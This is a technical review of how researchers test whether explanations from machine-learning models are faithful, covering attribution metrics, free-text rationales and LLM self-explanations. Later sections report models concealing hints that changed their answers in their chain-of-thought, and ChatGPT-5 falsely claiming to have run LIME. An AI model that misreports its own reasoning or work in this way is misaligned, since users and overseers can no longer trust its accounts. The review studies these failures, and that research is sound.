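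Their reasons had little to do with the prediction being explained. A third of the time they cited the method's theory or how recently it had been published. In another 32 per cent of cases they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which favours plausible explanations and could hide the faults an auditor is looking for. In 23 per cent they said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data. The study didn't specify what the explanation was for, so no choice could be right or wrong. But someone who preferred SHAP for its theory and then used it to advise defendants on what to change would face the problem the theorem describes.

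Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement or best documented, and five had no way to decide. Krishna and colleagues combine these 12 people to report that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. The other two said they would try to measure which explanation was more faithful.

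## Can faithfulness be measured?

Researchers have proposed many criteria for measuring an explanation's faithfulness. Most involve altering the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measuring how the output changes. These criteria can give conflicting results, just as attribution methods do.

### Removing the marked words

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two standard criteria for the faithfulness of highlights in 2020. Let f(x) be the model's probability for the label it predicted, and R the set of highlighted words.

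comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to maintain it. To test an attribution, an analyst turns its highest-scoring words into a highlight, often at several lengths, and averages the results.

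For "not bad", the model's probability of "positive" is 0.7. It is 0.4 with only "not" visible and 0.1 with only "bad" visible.

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

"Not" is the better highlight on both criteria. They could hardly disagree here, since removing one word of a two-word review is the same as keeping the other. But other highlights get odd scores. The blank review gets 0.5, so highlighting both words gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.2, and adding "bad" to the highlight makes it look less complete. An empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.2, better than the 0.3 for "not". In 2020, Carton and colleagues proposed comparing sufficiency with the result for an empty input, which would at least expose such cases.

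Yeh and colleagues (2019) test the scores themselves:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Here, I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. The product φ · I is the fall in the output that the scores predict, and the square bracket is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. If the changes mask words, φ · I is the sum of the masked words' scores.

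In "not bad", occlusion gives the two words scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and the Shapley formula gives them 0.25 and −0.05. If the analyst masks one word at a time, occlusion predicts every fall in the model's output exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.12. If she also masks both words together, as often as each word singly, occlusion predicts a fall of 0.9 for the pair when the real fall is 0.2, and its infidelity rises to 0.16. The Shapley values predict that fall exactly, and their infidelity drops to 0.08. Which explanation has the lower infidelity therefore depends on which changes she tries.

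### Strange inputs

The main objection to all these criteria is that removing words creates out-of-distribution inputs. A 20-word review cut down to three scattered words is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is strange and not because the missing words were important.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the conclusion but consider this argument too weak. They point out that if removing words changes a given trained model's prediction, the removal is unambiguously the cause. Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose developers train a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then test a word's importance by replacing it with a mask. Every test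 depends on the model's output for the mask, which never occurred in training, so that output comes from accidents such as the random starting weights. If the 0.5 for a fully masked "not bad" is similarly arbitrary, another training run might have produced 0.8, and any complete attribution would then have to divide −0.1 between the words instead of +0.2.

How one removes a word also matters. Hase and colleagues deleted random words from texts in five different ways and measured the accuracy of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, training ten copies of each per dataset. They removed the same words each time, so differences in accuracy came from the method of removal. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the word with a mask or made the network's attention skip it. Replacing it with an embedding of zeros, the baseline that the Integrated Gradients paper proposed for text, lowered accuracy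 by up to 10 points more than the mask did.

Their remedy is to train the model on shortened texts as well as complete ones. They added a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged, much as Vafa and colleagues did with GPT-2. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

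After the new training, the explanations often looked worse. Hase and colleagues used a program that tried random highlights and kept the one with the best result. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best highlight fell from 56 to 32 points out of 100. On a set of sentence pairs, sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4, although it changed little on the other datasets. A negative sufficiency means that the ordinary model was more confident with a few of the words than with all of them. An ordinary model behaves erratically on fragments, which makes it easy to find some subset of words that pushes its confidence towards 0 or 1. Its good results may be due in large part to this behaviour.

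This random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If sufficiency measured exactly what we want from an explanation, this would show that the search finds better explanations than LIME. If it doesn't, a program that searches for high scores will also exploit the metric's flaws.

The new training doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model a bank already uses, because the retrained model is a different one.

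### Retraining, editing and keeping the same amount

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another kind of retraining, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The analyst removes the highest-scoring features from every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A large fall suggests the removed features carried information. Retraining keeps the altered inputs within the new model's training distribution.

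But the new model's accuracy shows only what information remains in the data, not what the original model used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that relies on one of two equally useful features. For example, a lender's data might have two identical postcode columns, only one of which the model uses. A correct attribution marks that column. After its removal, the new model learns from the other column and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure. ROAR also scores explanations across a whole dataset, so it can't assess the one that a particular applicant received.

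Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and replaces the marked words with natural ones. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model, the editor, to replace them. The researchers mask the 10 per cent of words with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps to try to change the predicted label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10 per cent, stopping at half the text. They consider an attribution method more faithful if fewer words have to be replaced to change the label.

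They tested this on two versions of the language model Gemma, one fine-tuned on each classification task and one that follows instructions. An input counted as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 per cent of the original sentences. For the instruction-following version, masking words in film-review sentences produced such inputs 93 to 99 per cent of the time, deleting words did so 20 to 81 per cent of the time, and using the editor did so 1 to 11 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned version gave low figures for every kind of removal, but this may not mean much, because fine-tuning is known to make models worse at detecting unusual text.

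Two of the better-known attribution methods, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, did about as well as a random order on the film-review sentences. Changing the specialised model's label took 44.1 per cent of the words on average with Kernel SHAP, 45.7 with Integrated Gradients and 44.6 with a random order, compared with 33.5 when the size of the gradient determined the order. The comparison puts Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage, because it was run with only five steps, where 20 to 300 are usual. For the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat a random order on news articles. The test also depends on the editor, which might change the label through a quirk of the model that has little to do with the marked words.

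Huang and Chan address a different flaw in some recent tests, which avoid a hard cut-off by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Methods with higher average scores keep more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on a version of sufficiency where higher is better, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

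Their correction raises each of the m scores s to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the words:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, gives 0.81 and 0.09, which lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.45 without changing their order. When equal amounts were kept, random scores had the worst average for sufficiency on both language models tested. On the matching version of comprehensiveness, however, they did better than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The methods showed an advantage over random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the highest-scoring words were the wrong ones or the models need more context to do the task. Their test makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs are just as strange as before because it still replaces words with zeros.

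### Planting a feature

All these tests lack a ground truth, since nobody knows which features the model used. Zhou and colleagues created one by training models on data where only a planted feature could predict the label.

In one experiment, researchers randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of similar bird species, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered the pictures with one of the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A model that ignores the alteration can only guess, so it will be right about half the time. A model that is right more than 95 per cent of the time must be using the alteration, and 70 of the 100 models they trained reached that level. For these models, a correct attribution should put nearly all of its score, in absolute value, on the region where the alteration may appear.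 This applies even to unaltered pictures, because a model can also learn from the absence of a watermark.

An earlier test with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds did not use random labels. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could do well on it using the animals alone, so the background, the supposedly correct answer, was not the only correct one.

None of the five methods tested came consistently close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its score in the right region. But the average region covered 40 per cent of the picture, so a random map would have scored 40 per cent. Methods tended to do better when a watermark was present than when its absence decided the label. SHAP did better when the watermark was larger, which is unfortunate because people need the most help with artefacts they wouldn't notice themselves.

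The measure is somewhat strict. A map might give each pixel in the right region a score of 10 and every other pixel a score of 1. If the region covers a tenth of the picture, it gets only 53 per cent of the total score, although anyone looking at the map would spot the region immediately.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, so the birds again partly predicted the labels. They applied the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy to calculate how much credit the planted feature deserved. If 80 per cent of the labels are original and the model is nearly perfect, the feature deserves at least 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP's scores followed the expected pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. However, SHAP divides up the model's output for one picture rather than its accuracy over a dataset, so its scores need not match the credit calculated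 from accuracy.

For text, the researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could only do from the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent. Some of the weight on other words may reflect the articles, since attention weights mix information from several words. Even so, a reader could not tell from the attention weights that the model relied on the articles.

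Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. When the articles were the only clue, nearly all of these models selected them almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. Some models then selected decoys and missed real clues, even though the decoys didn't help the classifier.

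Planting features gives the clearest results of all these tests, but only about artefacts that someone thought to plant. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train a model with a known fault and check that their explanation method finds it before they use the method on a real model.

### What "faithful" leaves open

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the criteria would conflict even if strange inputs were not a concern. Its example is a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The paper compares three attributions, using the top two features of each as its highlight and masking one feature at a time to measure infidelity.

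| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. Attribution A gives the exact effect of removing each single feature, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own, because the first feature has little effect without the others. The criteria disagree even though there is no measurement error and adding a feature never lowers the model's output.

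According to Shanklin and colleagues, the conflict arises because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of scores or a highlight is ambiguous. Highlighting "not" could mean that the prediction depends on "not", which comprehensiveness tests, or that "not" is enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. A criterion also has to specify which altered inputs count and how to combine the results, for example by an average or a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in these terms and find that they differ only in these choices. They conclude that the question should be which criterion fits the use of the explanation, rather than which is correct.

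This account of the table above is convincing, but it is less convincing for every dispute about faithfulness, because the framework admits only criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the steps inside the network disagrees about the concept itself, and ROAR doesn't fit the framework either. Strange inputs also remain a problem, since a lender could specify precisely what it means by its explanation and still test it on applicants who could not exist.

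### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to a case where the law requires faithful explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty remains. One purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination, since a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to base it on race. Another is to show applicants where they fell short and let them correct errors.

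In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate such notices, and the bank later filed a patent application. Their procedure groups related features into factors and uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference applicant. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference is the easier part to judge. The researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The procedure also allows a reference just above the approval threshold, which Shanklin and colleagues argue for because the applicant wants to know why she was refused instead of approved. Similarly, one of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

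Attribution is harder when factors work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4 points (on a logarithmic scale) only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
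|---|---|---|
| short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't a general solution, because it has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, the notice would list neither, even though together they are why she was denied the loan. The law doesn't settle the matter, because a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask only that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking justify it. That would let a regulator object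 to the ranking itself, and not only to errors in computing it.

### Models built to have words removed

Some researchers would rather change the models than improve the tests. If a model has been trained to handle missing words, an input with a word removed is familiar to it, so the effect on its prediction is easier to interpret.

One way is to separate selection from prediction, as in the pipelines described earlier. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train a first model on complete texts and score the words with any attribution method. They then train a new classifier on only the highest-scoring 10 to 30 per cent. The selected words explain the second model, so the attribution method doesn't need to be faithful to the first. Their sufficiency is perfect by design because the second model sees nothing else.

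The drop in score varied with the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.94 on film reviews, against 0.95 for a model given the full text. On single sentences from reviews, which have few words that can be left out, it scored 0.81 against 0.90. In the other three tasks, the drop was between 0.01 and 0.05.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't explain why the system selected those words or how the classifier used them. Jacovi and Goldberg showed that the selection can also carry hidden signals. The design doesn't make comprehensiveness easier to test either, because removing the highlighted words leaves the classifier with no text.

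Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to Steerling-8B, a general language model from the company Guide Labs. They call an attribution faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a change to the input, and if that kind of change occurred in training. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked words, with anything from none to all of a passage masked, whereas ordinary language models are trained to predict the next word from text that rarely has gaps. The mask thus comes to represent "no information at this position" and can serve as a baseline that the model was trained on.

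The model also has an internal layer of concepts, such as sports or a formal tone. Its raw score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The exact sum does not guarantee that the labels are accurate. For example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender.

These properties require extra work and some loss of efficiency. Madsen and colleagues had to build a library of over 33,000 concepts and a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens with them. The concept layer takes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power for training. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models differ in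 many other ways. Better evidence comes from training smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. With scale, the models also scored better on measures of how well they used the concepts.

The case for the model's word scores is weaker. All four of the paper's interpretability measures concern concepts, so they don't test whether the word scores predict the effect of removing words. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change when a mask replaces it, but they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, which can give a different answer. They write that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the word, but training covers only the two ends of that path, not the blends of mask and word in between. A user of Steerling-8B who wants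 to know what a word contributed could mask it and run the model again.

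## Are free-text rationales more faithful than attributions?

An analyst can check an attribution for the basketball question by masking "hole" and running the model again, but she can't check the rationale "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" this way. That fact isn't in the question, and changing the question can't remove it from the model. Researchers therefore test for other properties that a faithful rationale should have.

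### Do the answer and the rationale fail together?

If the same computation produces the answer and the rationale, damage to the input that ruins one should ruin the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on joint models built from the language model T5, which wrote a label and then a rationale. They added random noise to the embedding of every input word, raised it in steps, and recorded how many labels changed. They also tracked the quality of the rationales, defined by how much they help another model find the correct answer:

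quality = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

With a noise variance of 10, the model still answered "have fun" to the question about eating a hamburger with friends, and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". With a variance of 20, the label consisted of fragments of the question, and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across that version of the CoS-E dataset, accuracy fell fastest between 15 and 20, and the rationales were worst at 20. The results on e-SNLI were similar.

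This evidence is weaker than it looks. Enough noise ruins any model's output, and two unrelated models given the same garbled question might well fail at similar noise levels. The joint model also writes its label before its rationale, so a garbled label alone could ruin the rationale.

Their other test checks more specifically whether both outputs depend on the same words. The researchers used gradients to score each input word's effect on the label and on the rationale. They then masked the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words that mattered most for one output, retrained the model, and measured the damage to the other output. On all three datasets, and in both directions, this did more damage than masking random words. Like ROAR, though, the test measures a retrained model rather than the original.

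Wiegreffe and colleagues regard association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose a model picks "full of air" because "hole" and "air" often occur together in its training data, and then writes a sentence about physics to explain the choice. Both outputs depend on "hole", so the model would pass a test of association, although the sentence has nothing to do with how the model chose its answer.

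A pipeline guarantees a stronger connection because its second model sees only the rationale, but this design has a drawback. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to answer from human-written rationales alone and then gave it rationales from other sources. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the rationales | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
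| people | 84.8 | 68.6 | 97.7 |
| joint model | 62.0 | 53.2 | 90.5 |
| first model of a pipeline | 53.5 | 45.5 | 89.1 |

The first model in a pipeline has to write a rationale for an answer it wasn't trained to find. On CoS-E, adding its rationales to the question lowered another model's accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Adding the joint model's rationales lowered it by 6 points.

CC-SHAP, a measure from Parcalabescu and Frank, also compares the inputs behind the answer with those behind the explanation, but without retraining. It uses SHAP to score how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of scores are. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this assumes the scores will match if the explanation is faithful. The scores can also match when the explanation is unfaithful, as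 the example of "hole" and "air" shows.

The measure also has the same weaknesses as attribution. Suppose a model calls "not bad" positive and explains why, and each word has an attribution score of 0.3 for the explanation. If the Shapley values for the answer are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", the cosine similarity between the explanation's scores and the answer's is 0.55. With occlusion scores of 0.6 and 0.3 for the answer instead, the similarity is 0.95. The same explanation can therefore look doubtful or excellent depending on the attribution method, and changing the baseline could have a similar effect.

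### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test explanations without using attribution. They train a program to change the predicted label by inserting one or a few words into the input. If the label changes, the new explanation should mention at least one of the inserted words.

In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the program inserted "blue" before "suit", the prediction changed to "contradiction". The new prediction is sensible, since the man's suit is black, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

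The researchers tested four designs based on T5, inserting words chosen by the program as well as random adjectives and adverbs. They found an insertion that changed the label but did not appear in the explanation for 31 to 37 per cent of e-SNLI inputs, 49 to 59 per cent of CoS-E inputs, and 43 to 52 per cent of inputs from ComVE, a task in which a model picks the sentence that contradicts common sense. One of the researchers read 800 of the outputs to check whether the explanations had paraphrased the inserted words, and found none that had.

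These figures aren't rates of unfaithfulness. The program tried only four positions per input with four candidates each, and a longer search would probably find more failures. An explanation that repeated the whole input would also always pass. On the other hand, an inserted word might change the label by shifting the model's reliance to another part of the text, and a faithful explanation could then reasonably mention that part instead of the word. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but didn't test it.

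Their other test turns the explanation into a new input. Many e-SNLI explanations follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y", so X and Y can become a new pair of sentences. For one pair about people talking outside a building, the model predicted that the second sentence didn't follow from the first, and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the new pair, it predicted that the second did follow, which contradicts its explanation.

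The researchers could rebuild 39 to 45 per cent of the e-SNLI inputs, and the model gave roughly a fifth of the rebuilt ones a different label. (The one-fifth estimate is based on the paper's table; its text gives a higher figure.) For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence in each pair with the explanation, and 23 to 40 per cent of the predictions changed. But the model then had to choose between a nonsensical sentence and a comment on it, a pair unlike those in its training data, so this test also has the problem of strange inputs. None of the four designs was consistently the most faithful.

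### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can also add something to a prompt that should not decide the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model picks B with the remark and another option without it, the remark changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this test on chain-of-thought prompting and found that models could follow such cues while giving other reasons. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, repeated the test on models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. It used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and found that the models didn't always mention the hints that changed their answers.

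Later work has extended the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares open-weight reasoning models from several families, because earlier studies had covered at most four models each. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning text and its final answer can differ in faithfulness, which matters for a user who sees only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that results also depend on where and how the prompt presents the cue, so a single disclosure rate for a model means little without the details of the test.

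Mayne and colleagues instead object that the test works only on models that are influenced by the hint, and the strongest models increasingly aren't. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." A model that ignores every planted hint may still leave out of its explanation whatever did influence its answer.

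Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for influences on a model's responses that nobody planted. They run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each. A second language model picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum. Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This mistake occurred in 26 of 30 responses. When the second model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it.

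In reasoning models, the procedure found many behaviours whose causes a reader could not easily predict from the written reasoning, including some where the reasoning was unfaithful. Undisclosed influences therefore also occur without artificial hints, though these examples don't show how common they are.

Collecting 30 responses also helps with an objection from Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, two runs on the same prompt will disagree 42 per cent of the time. A researcher who edited the prompt between runs could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the edit.

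### Words listed by the model

None of these tests scores attributions and free-text rationales on the same scale. Studies that compare self-explanations with attributions mostly ask the model to list or score the important words in its input. This makes removal tests possible, but it leaves out the facts and connections that are the main reason given for explaining in sentences.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models which words they needed to classify a text. They blacked out those words and asked for the label again in a new conversation, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list of words passed the test if the model could no longer classify the text. In other tests, the model itself blacked out the words or edited the text to get the opposite answer. For example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree.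 When asked for an edit that would reverse the decision, it changed the degree to computer science, and it accepted the edited résumé in a new conversation.

No kind of explanation was the most faithful for every model and task. On film reviews, edited texts were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and the model's own redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2's word lists were faithful on two other tasks but not film reviews. The study did not compare the word lists with computed attributions.

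Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, made that comparison and found a flaw that may explain some of the earlier inconsistency. Before any extra training, Mistral and Llama 2 performed so badly on two of the three tasks that they gave almost every text the same label. Masking the entire text changed fewer than 2 per cent of their labels, so no explanation could do well on a removal test. Madsen and colleagues had kept only the texts that a model classified correctly, but a model that always predicts "entailment" will classify some texts correctly regardless of their content.

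Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on each task first. They masked at most as many words as people had marked in each text, and counted how often the label changed. For the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, these are the percentages:

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| listed by the model | 16 | 33 | 22 |
| highest gradients | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| chosen at random | 27 | 27 | 28 |
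| marked by people | 50 | 50 | 51 |

Two of the three models listed words that mattered less than random ones. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the researchers had less to mask. The fine-tuning also taught the models to classify but not to list important words. On the other two tasks the gaps were smaller, but the best attribution method still beat the model's list every time.

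The result is less uniform on the one task that the models could already do, identifying a doctor's speciality from a short biography. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's own lists changed 37 per cent of its labels, compared with 29 per cent for the best attribution method. Attributions did better for the other two models.

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues. Brandl and Eberle compared word lists with layer-wise relevance propagation on film reviews and on news articles about forced labour. In the first version of the paper, they found the two about equally faithful. In the current version, which uses a newer set of models, they found the lists more faithful than both layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input, especially for the first 5 to 10 per cent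 of words masked.

The change is largely due to the order of masking. A list doesn't rank its words, so the researchers first removed the words whose removal lowered the model's score most. This order was based on the results of the test itself, while the order for the attributions came from their own rankings. When the researchers removed the listed words in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The experiment shows that the lists contain words that matter to the model, but a user who receives such a list wouldn't know which ones they are.

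The attributions were also at a disadvantage because they often gave the highest scores to parts of the prompt's formatting, such as the marker for the start of the text. The model may well need that marker, but a reader learns nothing about the article from its score.

### Matching records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, covering Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. In this database task, a model reads two records, such as entries for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 from different shops, and decides whether they describe the same thing. In the same response, it scores the importance of every field or every word and suggests an edit that would reverse the decision.

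Teofili and colleagues removed between a tenth and nine tenths of the features, highest-scoring first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the scores identify the features that matter most, accuracy drops early, so a smaller area is better. The models' own scores gave areas of 0.13 to 0.32, while Certa and Lemon, two methods that compute scores by changing the records, gave areas below 0.1. The models' suggested edits to whole fields reversed the decision 63 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for computed edits.

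The models' scores also depended on the wording of the request. The researchers asked for the same explanation either plainly, with step-by-step reasoning, or with ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the correlation between the resulting rankings was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6.

Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had produced the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and gave the formula for the weights, but it had not run LIME, and in some replies it acknowledged that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude replied that it had not run LIME and described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that agree. Llama described different methods for different records, including word frequency and embedding similarity. Claude's description may be the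 most believable, but the researchers didn't check whether its scores followed the rule.

The comparison somewhat favours the computed scores. Certa copies values from other records into the one being examined and counts how often the decision flips, and Lemon fits a formula to the effects of masking. Explanations based on such experiments have an advantage on a removal test, just as occlusion scores perfectly on a test that removes one word at a time. That advantage still matters to an engineer who wants to know which field caused a false match, because the test addresses much the same question.

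Testing features by altering records takes many queries, because each altered record has to be sent to the language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, Ellmer, which collects the features that the model ranks highest under the three kinds of request and tests only those. It was nearly as accurate as the full methods and used between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens. This seems a sensible use of self-explanations, since a wrong suggestion wastes a few queries but doesn't enter the explanation unchecked.

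The three comparisons tested self-explanations against different attribution methods. Fayyaz and colleagues used attention and gradients on fine-tuned models, Brandl and Eberle used gradients and relevance propagation on models without fine-tuning, and Teofili and colleagues used methods based on direct experiments on the model. The advantage of attributions is clearest in Teofili and colleagues' study and in Fayyaz and colleagues' results after fine-tuning. The main result in favour of word lists depends on an ordering that a user wouldn't have.

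### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for self-explanations, and they test sentences, not lists of words. Their principle is that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at guessing the model's answers in similar cases. A model receives a description of a patient, for example, and gives a diagnosis with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the diagnosis and the description of a similar patient, and predicts what the first model will say about that patient. It does so once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

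gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The similar patients came from real datasets and differed in at most two features, so the researchers avoided strange inputs.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11 and 37 per cent. The gains varied more between subjects, from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers limits the possible gain. The researchers estimated this limit for two models, at 78 and 91 per cent, and the measured gain for both was well below it, at about 35 per cent.

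Some explanations were worse than having no explanation. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, on the stated principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

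Better predictions don't prove that an explanation describes the model, because any sensible explanation of a diagnosis might help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's |
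|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
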